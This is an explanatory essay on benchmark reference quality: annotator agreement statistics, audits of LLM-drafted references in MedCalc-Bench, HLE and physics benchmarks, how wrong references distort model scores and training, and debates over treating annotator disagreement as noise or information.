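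The last row matters most for a benchmark, since a team usually keeps an answer that both annotators support. When both annotators in the less careful pair support an answer, it has a 17% chance of being wrong, compared with 10% if they had never seen a draft.

A high kappa is easy to misread as high accuracy. When annotators are independent and equally accurate, and the labels are evenly split, Gwet's formula reduces to $\kappa = (2a-1)^2$, where $a$ is each annotator's accuracy. A reader who saw the kappa of 0.75 in this example and assumed that the annotators had worked independently would conclude that each was right about 93% of the time, when each is actually right 79% of the time.

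Real annotators don't adopt drafts at a fixed rate, and their mistakes are probably not independent of the model's. A question that misleads the model may well mislead the annotators too, in which case both annotators would uphold a wrong draft even more often.

Agreement and accuracy can rise together when people revise answers. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), people answered questions and then revised either their own answers or someone else's. Krippendorff's alpha rose on all three tasks, from 0.819 to 0.892 on one that used film ratings, and the revisions also made the answers more accurate. But alpha doesn't measure accuracy, which has to be checked separately, and the shared starting points may have contributed to its rise.

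Copying can also create agreement after the annotators have finished. In the dataset that Kulshreshtha and colleagues studied, two people independently labelled almost every message. On the messages they audited, the official answer key matched the first annotator's labels exactly 83.4% of the time and the second's 76.1% of the time. The key favoured the first annotator because, when the two disagreed and no further check took place, the software kept the first annotator's version in 98.7% of cases. The first annotator was not better, since an expert who relabelled the messages from scratch matched each of them about equally often, on 70.5%.

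### What AlignBench's agreement figures test

AlignBench's makers also report high agreement, but between their LLM judge and human raters. Liu and colleagues took 400 questions and the answers of eight models, 3,200 answers in all, and asked people to rate each answer from 1 to 5. They then compared these ratings with GPT-4's scores in three ways:

| Measure | AlignBench's judge | GPT-4 with a general prompt |
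|---|---|---|
| Correlation per sample | 0.638 | 0.618 |
| Correlation per system | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Pairwise agreement, without ties | 0.753 | 0.751 |

A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The first figure, 0.638, is a moderate correlation. Liu and colleagues calculated a correlation for each sample and then averaged them, so the figure describes how well the judge's scores track people's opinions of individual answers.

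For the second figure, they averaged each model's scores over the questions and correlated the eight averages. Averaging removes most of the random error in individual scores. The eight models also ranged from GPT-4 to a small Chinese version of Llama 2, so almost any sensible judge would put them in roughly the right order. GPT-4 as a judge with a general prompt did just as well. The 0.998 correlation is good evidence that the judge can separate strong models from weak ones, but weak evidence that it can rank two models as close as ChatGLM-turbo and ERNIE Bot, which were 0.1 points apart.

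The third figure is the easiest to interpret. When the human rater and the judge each preferred one of the two answers, they preferred the same one 75.3% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so this corresponds to a kappa of about 0.5. On open-ended questions that ask for advice or opinion, they agreed 67.9% of the time, a kappa of about 0.36.

None of these figures shows whether the references are correct, because the human raters, like the judge, scored the answers against them. In their appendix, Liu and colleagues give a case where GPT-4 followed a wrong reference. The question asked which country bordering China has the highest GDP, and the reference answer was Japan, which has no land border with China. A model answered India, which Liu and colleagues give as the correct answer, and GPT-4 marked it as a factual error. A human rater who trusted the reference would have done the same,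 and this would have counted as agreement with the judge, so a wrong reference can make the judge look more reliable.

The appendix discusses a few references, but neither it nor the main text reports a measure of agreement on them. Liu and colleagues could have measured agreement by asking a second person to answer some of the questions or to check the drafts independently of the first annotator. They also don't report how often the human raters agreed with each other. This makes the 0.638 harder to interpret, since a judge can hardly be expected to predict people's ratings much better than other people can.

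### What recent benchmarks report

James cites a 2024 survey by Klie and colleagues of 591 language datasets, which found that many papers reported kappa or a similar coefficient without considering how unevenly the labels were distributed, how many items people had checked or how much expertise those people had. Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 that rely on experts report a wide range of agreement figures, only some of which concern the reference answers.

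The most direct evidence comes from people who write the reference answers separately. For *MetaRigor* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can combine the results of medical and other studies, two researchers wrote the reference answers independently and then discussed their differences. Before the discussion, they agreed on 816 of 828 numbers (98.6%) and on 94.5% to 97.0% of the other material. These percentages are not corrected for chance agreement. The correction matters little for numbers, because two people rarely write down the same wrong number by accident, but it matters more for ratings with only a few possible values.

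For *LaoBench* (2025), a benchmark in Lao, three annotators independently labelled the correct answers to 500 items and reached a Fleiss's kappa of 0.87. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a second round of labelling on 50 items, done without access to the original labels. Cohen's kappa was 0.87 for whether a text sounded natural and 0.62 for factual accuracy. The disagreements about facts were typically over whether an omission counted as an error, which people who correct long drafts also disagree about.

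Other benchmarks measure how often graders agree about model answers. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of OpenAI's medical benchmark HealthBench, two physicians decided whether answers met specific criteria. They agreed on 75.6% of 911 criteria, with a kappa of 0.51. This suggests that about a quarter of the verdicts depend on which physician gives them, but it doesn't show whether the criteria are medically correct.

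In *JHealthBench-L*, the two physicians scored 0.756 against each other. The final labels, which settled their disagreements, scored 0.858 against one physician and 0.898 against the other. Most of this apparent improvement is arithmetic. If the final label keeps every shared verdict and sides with one physician in every dispute, its average agreement with them must be $0.756 + 0.244/2 = 0.878$, which is the average of the two published scores.

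*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) avoids this circularity. Three senior physicians judged the answers to 159 questions without seeing each other's verdicts. The paper then compares each physician's verdict with the shared verdict of the other two, or with a fourth physician's decision if those two disagreed, so no one is compared with a key that contains their own verdict.

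Agreement can be low when experts judge whether a question is good enough to include. *WirelessMathBench-XL* (2025) reports that pairs of experts scoring a candidate problem out of five gave the same score 32.5% of the time and came within one point 79.6% of the time. Scores picked at random would match 20% of the time and come within one point 52% of the time. The paper states that these records do not establish high reliability. *L2-Bench* (2026), on language teaching, also reports that its experts did not agree strongly. It attributes this partly to having only about three raters per item and partly to the task being subjective. The second explanation is more convincing, because having few raters makes alpha less certain but doesn't systematically lower it.

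Agreement can't be calculated when each answer has only one author. In *IndoNutriQA*, Fatyanosa, Erliana and colleagues (2026) explain that this was true of all 911 of their clinical nutrition answers, so a kappa for the references is "not defined". One of the two things they published instead is a check of 50 references, in which three experts flagged three answers as wrong or contestable and criticized two more in their comments. The experts thus faulted 6% to 10% of the sample, but with only 50 items, an observed rate of 10% is compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 22%. Two of the three experts had also written some of the references, so they were not fully independent.

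The second is how well the experts agreed when they rated models' answers. For one pair of experts, weighted kappa was 0.78 on factual accuracy, 0.75 on completeness and only 0.16 on clinical safety. An overall average would have hidden how little they agreed on safety. Some of that disagreement may be legitimate, and adding more raters would not remove it.

| Benchmark | What people judged separately | Agreement | Does it test the references? |
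|---|---|---|---|
| *MetaRigor* | The reference answers, before discussion | 94.5–98.6% | Yes |
| *LaoBench* | The correct answer | Fleiss's kappa 0.87 | Yes, for 500 items |
| *Autorubric* | The labels of 50 items | Cohen's kappa 0.51–0.87 | Yes, for half the dataset |
| *MTBBench* | Whether a finished question and answer are good | Fleiss's kappa 0.79 | Partly, as the experts saw the answer first |
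| *JHealthBench-L* | Whether a model's answer meets a criterion | Cohen's kappa 0.51 | No |
| Fatyanosa and colleagues | The quality of models' answers | Weighted kappa 0.16–0.78 | No, but a separate check does |

*Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (2026), which describes a benchmark on aviation safety reports, has the clearest statement about shared drafts. Reviewers submitted their own annotations and later approved a common reference. The paper does not count that approval as independent agreement, since everyone was approving the same text. Its agreement figures cover only the earlier submissions, for 232 of 300 reports, and only whether a reviewer had entered anything in a category. Two reviewers who named different causes for the same incident would count as agreeing.

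## How many wrong references survive human checking, and what do they do to scores?

To find out how many of a benchmark's references are wrong, someone has to work out the answers again and compare them with the stored ones, because agreement figures don't measure the error rate. The most thorough such audit of references that came partly from a model covers MedCalc-Bench, a medical benchmark.

*MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tests models on calculations that doctors usually do with an online calculator. In each of the 1,047 test questions, the model gets a patient's case notes and has to work out a value, such as a kidney function estimate or a stroke risk score. The questions cover 55 different calculations. For each one, the model has to know the formula, find the right numbers in the notes and do the arithmetic.

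GPT-3.5 picked out suitable notes from more than 180,000, and GPT-4 extracted the numbers each formula needed. Medical professionals then "verified and corrected" these numbers. According to the paper's supplement, these professionals were among the paper's authors. A separate program for each calculation then computed the reference answer from the corrected numbers.

Some of the references did not depend on GPT-4. No suitable notes were found for 21 of the calculations, so 20 notes for each were invented by clinicians or generated from templates. GPT-4 had read the notes for the remaining test questions, about 627.

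### Three passes over the same labels

Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) re-examined the whole test set in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*. They had little physician time, so they used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, to decide where to spend it.

In the first phase, Ye and colleagues gave Gemini the notes, the question, the stored answer, the numbers GPT-4 had extracted and a description of the rule the program had applied, and let it look up the official formula on the web. They ran it five times on each question and flagged the stored answer only if at least four runs found a clinically meaningful error. They flagged 279 answers (26.6%), spread over 40 of the 55 calculations. One physician picked seven of these from his own field and agreed with Gemini's criticism of all seven.

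In the second phase, Gemini saw only the notes and the question, so the old answer couldn't influence it. It could run code and search the web, and it could reply that the notes did not contain enough information. Ye and colleagues recorded a new answer if at least four of five runs agreed, or if three agreed and another came very close. They got a new answer for 887 questions. The new answer differed from the old one by more than 5% on 220 of these, and Gemini found that no answer was possible on another 66. These 286 questions make up 27.3% of the test set.

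In the third phase, three physicians, all authors of the audit, worked out answers to 50 of the questions on which the old and new answers differed most. Each question went to one physician, who did not see either answer. Ye and colleagues then counted how often each set of answers matched the physician's:

| Answers | Matches with the physician | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 of 50 (20%) | 11–33% |
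| Recomputed | 37 of 50 (74%) | 60–84% |

Ye and colleagues chose the 50 questions because the answers disagreed, so the 20% is not an accuracy rate for MedCalc-Bench as a whole. The original answers would have done far better on a random sample.

### How many labels are really wrong?

Ye and colleagues conclude that at least 27% of the test labels are likely wrong or impossible to compute. "At least" is a little strong, because the physicians sided with the original answer on 10 of the 50 disputed questions they reviewed. If those 50 are typical of all 286 disputed questions, about 229 of the original answers are wrong, or 22% of the test set. The confidence interval for the physicians' verdicts gives a range of 18% to 24%.

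The true figure could be above or below that range. The 50 questions had unusually large disagreements, so the original answers may be right more often on the rest of the 286. But Ye and colleagues counted a whole-number score below 20 as a match if it was within one point of the physician's, while MedCalc-Bench requires an exact match. Some of the 10 original answers they counted as correct might therefore still cause a correct model answer to be marked wrong. The estimate also assumes that the original answers were right on all 160 questions for which Gemini's runs never settled on an answer. If half of those were wrong, the total would rise to about 30%.

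The first two phases gave almost the same rate, which Ye and colleagues treat as a sanity check. The check is weak because Gemini did the work in both phases and could have misread a scoring rule the same way both times. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that majority voting doesn't remove such errors. They also cite a 2025 study in which Wang and colleagues reviewed the same test set with clinicians and recommended dropping only 10.3% of it. Some of the disputed questions have more than one defensible answer, for example because the notes describe several visits and the question doesn't specify which one.

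The recomputed answers are not fully reliable either. They differed from the physician's answer on 13 of the 50 questions, and on at least three of those, the original answer also differed from the physician's.

### What the checkers could have caught

One of the wrong labels concerns the anion gap, a measure of acid in the blood that doctors adjust for albumin, a blood protein. The patient's sodium was 136, chloride 101 and bicarbonate 5. With the usual adjustment, the answer is

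$$(136 - 101 - 5) + 2.5 \times (4 - \text{albumin}).$$

The notes don't give an albumin level, so the question has no answer. GPT-4 took the patient's hemoglobin, 17.1 grams per decilitre, and recorded it as albumin. No living person has that much albumin in their blood. The program then computed $30 + 2.5 \times (4 - 17.1) = -2.75$, which became the reference answer.

This is undercorrection, since a person checked the number and let it through. The mistake is understandable, because a checker who searched the notes for 17.1 would have found it. Crowdworkers in Beck and colleagues' study made a similar mistake when they accepted emissions figures from the wrong year or scope.

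Another question asks for a sodium level corrected for high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar was dangerously low, at 33 milligrams per decilitre. GPT-4 had extracted both numbers correctly and the arithmetic was right:

$$141 + 0.024 \times (33 - 100) = 139.392.$$

The calculation simply doesn't apply to this patient. Someone who checked only the extracted numbers would have approved them.

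A third error was in the program for the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures how conscious a patient is. The program counted one component twice. Even careful checking of the extracted numbers would not have revealed this, and such a bug can make many references wrong at once. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, found and fixed more than 20 errors in the programs. In that audit, GPT-5.2-Thinking scored 95% to 97%, and most of its remaining "errors" came from wrong references or ambiguous questions. A model would be unlikely to score this high if a quarter of the references were still wrong, so Krohn-Grimberghe was probably testing on a much cleaner dataset than the original release.

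Of these three errors, only the hemoglobin one shows annotators failing at their assigned task. The other two arose in steps that checking the extracted numbers did not cover, which shows how a benchmark can be "manually reviewed" and still have many wrong answers. Ye and colleagues give an example of each type of error but don't report how common each type is, so the 27% can't be read as an undercorrection rate. Calculating that rate would also require knowing how many of GPT-4's mistakes the checkers fixed.

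### Sixteen to twenty-three points

In February 2026 Ye and colleagues tested four leading models on the 887 questions that had new answers. The models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the original references, and the same outputs scored 16 to 23 points higher against the new ones.

That gain may be somewhat overstated. The 887 questions are the ones Gemini answered consistently, which tend to be easier, and most of the new references are Gemini's answers. If other models tend to give the same answers as Gemini, their scores rise even where Gemini is wrong. But the physicians' verdicts show that the new references are much better where the two sets differ, so most of the gain is probably real.

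The original references stayed in use after their makers began to replace them in November 2025. In January 2026 Anthropic published benchmark scores for four of its Claude models without naming the version of MedCalc-Bench it had used. Ye and colleagues ran two of the four on the original release and on version 1.2:

| Model | Anthropic's figure | Original release | Version 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
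| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.9% | 50.7% | 65.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.4% | 62.6% | 80.5% |

Anthropic's figures are closer to the results on the original release, so the company probably used that one. Corrections explain only part of the difference between the last two columns, because version 1.2 also replaced about 70% of the test questions and annotations. Researchers seem to have noticed the audits. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026), for example, uses a corrected release because of them.

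### When a model learns from the wrong answers

Developers also use benchmark answers for training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a question many times and gets a reward whenever its answer matches the reference, which makes similar answers more likely. If the reference is wrong, the model is rewarded for giving the same wrong answer.

Ye and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the same 4,593 training questions. One copy got its rewards from the original references and the other from recomputed ones. Everything else was the same. They scored both copies on the 50 questions that the physicians had answered:

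| Training references | Before training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 28% | 38.4% |
| Recomputed | 28% | 51.9% |

The copy with the original references still improved a good deal, because most of those references were right and the model also had to learn the task's format. But it gained less than half as much as the other copy.

The 13.5-point gap comes from questions that Ye and colleagues picked for disagreement, where the choice of references matters most. On all 887 questions, the gap was 8.7 points. That comparison favors the second copy, because Gemini produced the references for both that copy's training and most of the test. The fairest comparison may be on three other medical tests, including two later releases of MedCalc-Bench. The second copy's advantage on those tests was only about one point. Wrong references clearly harmed the model's performance on the task,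 but the experiment gives little evidence that they damaged its broader medical ability.

### Do experts write better references?

On very hard questions, references written by people don't have far fewer errors than MedCalc-Bench, so its error rate isn't a strong argument against machine drafts. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 questions at the edge of human expertise, with answers by the specialists who wrote them. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of HLE's chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong.

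Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, went through the whole set. Outside experts first judged each question and its answer, several models attempted it eight times, and in-house experts decided whether to keep it as it was. If they saw a fixable flaw, two teams of experts repaired it independently and a further expert settled on the final version. The result was:

| Outcome | Questions | Share |
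|---|---|---|
| Sound as written | 668 | 27% |
| Repaired | 1,143 | 46% |
| Uncertain | 689 | 28% |

Many repairs changed only the answer's explanation, which is not used in scoring, and others fixed notation, so 46% is not the share of references that were incorrect.

The models' scores allow a better estimate. Zhai and colleagues tested models on the text-only questions before and after the repairs, and separately on those where the repair had changed the question or the answer:

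| Model | All, before | All, after | Changed, before | Changed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

Apart from random variation between runs, only the changed questions can raise the overall score. GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on those questions and 10 points overall, so they must make up about 26% of the set. The other models' gains imply a similar share. This is close to the share of flagged labels in MedCalc-Bench, although the 26% includes questions where the statement was faulty but the answer was correct.

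The corrections narrowed the score gaps between some models. DeepSeek-V3.2 trailed GPT-5.2 by 8.5 points before the corrections and by 6.9 after. The order of the models stayed the same.

The repaired questions were easier than the rest. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 47.5% on them after the repair, but only about 33% on the unchanged ones. One likely reason is that HLE included only questions on which leading models' answers were marked wrong. An easy question with a wrong reference would have passed that filter, as it could have passed AlignBench's difficulty filter. Another possible reason is that models proposed the corrected answers after seeing earlier models' responses. Experts made the final decisions, but these proposals could have anchored them, which would make the new references a little too close to models' usual answers.

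The experts who made the repairs also had to use judgement. One HLE question is about speculative decoding, in which a small model suggests words and a large one accepts or rejects them. The task is to say what percentage of suggestions the large model should accept if the two models are identical. The original answer was slightly less than 100%, which is what an engineer would measure, because rounding on real hardware makes the two copies differ a little. The repaired answer is exactly 100%, which is correct in theory.

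### Sorting the errors in physics

A model can also lose marks when the reference is right. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists examine 308 apparent errors by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on six benchmarks. They attributed 194 to the question or the reference, 95 to the grading and 19 to the model.

Most of the grading errors came from programs that compared formulas. For one problem about a rope around three balls, the reference was $\sqrt{6}P/18$ and the model answered $P/(3\sqrt{6})$. These are equal, but the program gave the answer no marks. An LLM judge would probably have avoided this mistake, but it would not have helped with the 194 flawed questions and references.

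Those flaws were common whether the questions came from existing exercises or from experts who wrote them for the benchmark:

| Benchmark | Source of the questions | Flawed questions or references |
|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | Existing exercises | 13 of 100 |
| UGPhysics | Existing exercises | 18 of 100 |
| PRISM-Physics | Existing exercises | 26 of 100 |
| HLE-Physics | Experts | 86 of 202 |
| CMT-Benchmark | Experts | 30 of 50 |

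The expert-written sets did worse, probably because their questions are harder and nobody had used them in a classroom first. The counts include questions that leave out a necessary assumption, so they overstate the share of references that are simply wrong. But for every set except CMT-Benchmark, the physicists looked only at questions the model had failed on every attempt, so they would have missed any flawed reference that the model had matched.

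This choice also explains the rise in the HLE-Physics score. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 47.3% to 78.7% after Ansari and colleagues removed the 86 flawed questions. If the model had earned nothing on those 86, removing them would by itself have raised its score to $47.3 \times 202/116 \approx 82.4\%$. The rise therefore comes from removing questions the model had failed. Removing them is fair if they really were flawed, but the score would have risen in the same way if the physicists had been too quick to judge questions flawed.

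### When the model is right and the expert is wrong

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) show in *TheoPhysEval* how a strong model can expose errors in human work. They asked specialists for 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems, each of which a world expert could typically solve within a day. Every answer had to be easy to check and hard to guess.

GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, at first seemed to have failed several problems. When Chandra and colleagues went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. After the specialists corrected these, Astra's answers to those problems were all right, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

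Chandra and colleagues don't say how many solutions changed, but even three would be 6% of the set. The specialists had chosen these problems themselves, often by adapting their own published calculations, so they had better conditions than almost any annotator. The corrections are also convincing because the answers are numerical. If a specialist redoes the work and gets the same unguessable number as Astra, the match is very unlikely to be an accident, even if the specialist saw Astra's answer first.

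### How a wrong reference changes a score

A short formula shows what wrong references do to a model's total. Let $e$ be the share of questions with a wrong reference. Let $p$ be the share of the other questions that the model gets right, and $q$ the chance that its answer matches a wrong reference. The model earns marks for correct answers where the reference is sound, which contribute $(1-e)p$, and for mistaken answers where the reference contains the same mistake, which contribute $eq$. Its measured score is therefore

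$$S = (1-e)p + eq.$$

Suppose that 20% of the references are wrong and that two models each get 90% of the sound questions right. The first rarely makes the same mistakes as the references, with $q = 0.05$. The second makes half of them, perhaps because it comes from the same family as the drafter:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Marks from sound references | $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$ | $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$ |
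| Marks from wrong references | $0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.01$ | $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.10$ |
| Measured score | 73% | 82% |

The models are equally good on the sound questions, but the second leads by nine points. With these values of $e$ and $q$, the two would tie if the second model got only about 79% of the sound questions right. A model that never made a mistake would score 80%, which is lower than the second model's score in the table.

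If $q$ is the same for every model, wrong references do less harm. They lower the scores of good models and shrink the gaps between models to $1-e$ of their true size, but they don't change the order. This may be why the models in Zhai and colleagues' test kept the same ranking. The gap between Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on MedCalc-Bench was 11.9 points on the original release and 15.2 on version 1.2. An error rate of 22% in the original references would shrink the gap by about that much, but the two releases differ in so many questions that the match may be a coincidence.

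On the HLE questions that Zhai and colleagues changed, the models in the table above had matched the original reference 8% to 20% of the time. Some of those references were right and only the question was faulty, so $q$ for wrong references was probably lower. People had written these answers, and there is no particular reason to expect a model to make the same mistake as a specialist. There is much more reason to expect it to repeat a mistake from a similar model's draft, especially one that a human checker also found plausible. In Berzak and colleagues' experiment, parsers scored higher in this way when they had drafted the reference.

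The formula also fits the MedCalc-Bench results reasonably well. The old and new references differ on 286 of the 887 questions, so $e$ is about 0.32 if the old references are wrong on all 286. A model with $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.1$ would then score 64% against the old references, which is within the range that Ye and colleagues measured.

Correcting a score requires knowing both how many references are wrong and how often the model's answers match the wrong ones. If a model scores 73% on a benchmark with 20% wrong references, its accuracy on the questions with correct references is $(0.73 - 0.2q)/0.8$, where $q$ is the fraction of wrong references it matches. That is 91% if the model matches none of them and 79% if it matches half. Measuring $q$ requires finding the wrong references and checking the model's answers to those questions.

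The same reasoning applies to an LLM judge that gives marks from 1 to 10, with average marks in place of $p$ and $q$, as long as the judge follows the reference. GPT-4 did so on the AlignBench question about China's neighbours. A judge that sometimes overrules wrong references would reduce the damage to scores, but it might also overrule some correct ones.

### The errors an audit can't see

Shared mistakes are also the hardest to find. The easiest way to audit a benchmark is to check only the questions that a strong model fails, as Ansari and colleagues did for four of their six benchmarks. This can find only the wrong references that differ from the model's answers, a share $e(1-q)$ of all questions. In a benchmark of 1,000 questions with 200 wrong references, auditors would check about 190 of the wrong references if the model had $q = 0.05$, but only 100 if it had $q = 0.5$. Models that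 make the same mistakes would still get marks for the other 100.

An audit that uses the drafter or a close relative is therefore likely to find fewer errors and make the benchmark look better than it is. Ye and colleagues used a Google model to check numbers that an OpenAI model had extracted, which should help, but both models could still have misread some of the notes in the same way. Shared errors are possible even in theoretical physics, where some of the specialists in Chandra and colleagues' study had used AI tools to solve their own problems. An error from such a tool could have matched Astra's answer and passed as correct.

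## When annotators disagree, is one of them wrong?

Two annotators can give different answers because one of them made a mistake, or because the question has more than one good answer. Four causes are worth separating:

| Cause | Example | Is someone wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| A slip | In the AlignBench bead puzzle, an annotator finds the right remainder, 6, but miscounts the beads and writes "green" | Yes |
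| Missing knowledge | A user wants an algorithm for finding a generator of a multiplicative group, and a model suggests the sieve of Eratosthenes. The sieve finds prime numbers, but an annotator who doesn't know number theory may accept it | Yes |
| An ambiguous question | "Pretend you are a postgresql server" could call for a self-description or for replies that look like a database's output | Not necessarily |
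| Values or taste | One person wants a short answer on whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and another wants a full guide | No |

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, discuss the prompts behind the last three examples. They examined two datasets in which several people judged the same pairs of chatbot answers, and found conflicting preferences on 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. They traced 14% of the conflicts in the first dataset and 24% in the second to errors in the answers. Style or an underspecified prompt contributed to more than three-quarters of the conflicts, and the most common cause was the length of the answers.

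These shares are rough. Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes of disagreement from the answers, without asking the annotators, and agreed only moderately with each other about those causes (a kappa of 0.58 to 0.59). They may also have missed some factual errors. Choosing the better of two answers also leaves more room for taste than deciding whether a fact is right.

### Asking the same people again

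A more direct way to tell a mistake from a defensible answer is to ask the person who gave it to review it. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences and said whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. They could choose more than one label and had to write a reason for each. At least a month later, the same four people read all the labels and reasons, without names, and judged whether each reason made sense. A label counted as an error if nobody who had chosen it still stood by their reason.

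By this test, 37.6% of the pairs had at least one wrong label. Removing the wrong labels only reduced the disagreement, from an average of 1.76 different labels per pair to 1.50. These figures are probably higher than they would be for ordinary questions, because Weber-Genzel and colleagues drew the pairs from a set on which earlier annotators had disagreed.

Whether a label counts as an error or as legitimate variation also depends on who judges it. In one pair, the first sentence gives a price for newspaper inserts that "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents", and the second says that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator called this a contradiction and later rejected their own reason for the label, but two of the other three annotators accepted it. The label is therefore an error if the annotator's own later judgment decides, but valid if the majority of the others does. The annotator may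 also have been persuaded by the other reasons, which is not quite the same as having made a mistake.

Annotators don't always agree even with themselves. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a finding that annotators contradicted their own earlier answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks.

### Disagreement as noise

In the traditional view, every question has one right answer and disagreement is error around it. Xu and Jurgens trace the standard statistical version to a 1979 method by Dawid and Skene, which estimates the hidden answers and each annotator's error rates together. It can overrule a majority. Suppose that three annotators who are each right 60% of the time say yes, and two who are right 90% of the time say no. If yes and no were equally likely to begin with and the annotators err independently, the odds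 in favor of no are

$$\frac{(0.9/0.1)^2}{(0.6/0.4)^3} = \frac{81}{3.375} = 24$$

to 1.

People who hold this view also treat disagreement as a sign that the instructions need work. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call this approach prescriptive, because annotators apply a written standard and not their own opinion. They tested it on hate speech, where opinions differ widely. Three groups of 20 people labeled the same 200 Twitter posts:

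| Instructions | Percentage agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Rewriting the question can reduce disagreement as well as rewriting the guidelines can. In *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (2023), agreement among people labeling deliberately ambiguous sentences had a kappa of 0.12. Kappa rose to 0.67 when they labeled versions that spelled out one meaning, so most of the disagreement had come from the wording rather than a difference of opinion.

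### Disagreement as information

In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) argues that a single label often discards something true. She prefers the word "variation" because "disagreement" implies that two views can't both hold. She objects to requiring one answer where several are plausible, which one study she cites found in at least 20% of its data. She accepts a single answer for questions like the capital of Italy, and she treats slips of attention as errors.

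Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, make a similar case and extend it to subjects that most people consider objective. They cite kappas of only 0.23 to 0.29 for some medical judgements, such as grading slides of ovarian cancer. They warn that on a hard question most annotators can be wrong and the real experts can be in the minority. In the weak form of their proposal, researchers collect many judgements and then reduce them to one, while in the strong form they keep all of the judgements for training and testing.

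This side can reply that although detailed guidelines made people agree in the hate speech experiment, someone had to decide what the guidelines would say, and a kappa of 0.78 shows only that annotators can follow them. Röttger and colleagues say much the same, and recommend that dataset makers choose openly between one standard and a survey of opinions. The statistical method also has a weakness. It estimates who is reliable largely from how often people agree with one another, so if most annotators share a misconception, it can rate the experts as unreliable.

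The traditional side has good reasons for wanting a single answer. Storing every annotator's answer also preserves their mistakes, and five annotators are too few to represent a population's views. Röttger and colleagues think that takes dozens or even hundreds of people per question. A person who applies for a loan or looks up a drug dose also needs one answer, and a benchmark has to reward the model that gives it.

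Some disagreements happen because an annotator is wrong, but not all do. Adjudication suits disagreements caused by slips or missing knowledge, and a clearer question suits those caused by ambiguity. Differences in taste don't need fixing. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) found some support for matching the remedy to the cause when people rated how toxic online comments were. Extra context reduced individual uncertainty by 25.7% on the most ambiguous tenth of the comments, and guidelines from group discussion reduced disagreement by 11.2% on the most disputed tenth. But adding context to every comment raised disagreement by 3.5%, perhaps because people who understood a comment better could disagree about it with more confidence.

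The cause of a disagreement isn't always obvious. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that language models disagree with people mainly on texts that people also disagree about, and takes this as evidence that the texts or the instructions are ambiguous. That is plausible, but a text that requires rare knowledge would also lead people to disagree and models to make mistakes.

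### Three votes out of five

When annotators don't agree, the rule for combining their judgements determines the ground truth. Suppose that GPT-4's draft for the AlignBench clarinet question says that the two instruments are in different keys. Five annotators review it, and three would change the answer to "the same, B flat" while two would keep it. The reference then depends on how many votes an answer needs and on what happens if neither gets enough:

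| Votes needed | Reference if the draft stands by default | Reference if the team drops unsettled questions |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five | The same | The same |
| Four of five | Different | None |
| All five | Different | None |

A model that answers "the same, B flat" could score an 8 under the three-of-five rule and a 1 or 2 under either of the others if the draft stands, even though the model and the five judgements are unchanged. If a fourth annotator switched to "the same", the four-of-five rule would also give that answer, but under unanimity one person could still keep the draft in place.

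A vote of three to two is also an uncertain measurement. If 60% of all suitable annotators favor "the same", a panel of five will produce these results:

| Votes needed | "The same" | "Different" | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 68% | 32% | 0% |
| Four of five | 34% | 9% | 58% |
| All five | 8% | 1% | 91% |

A stricter rule rarely stores the minority's answer, but it leaves most contested questions without a reference.

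Stricter agreement rules leave more items without a label. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015) assigns a label when at least three of five annotators agree, which left 2.0% of the validated sentence pairs without one. Requiring all five to agree would have kept only 58.3% of the pairs. If the reported 89.0% average match with the final label covers all five votes on every pair, requiring four would have kept about 93%.

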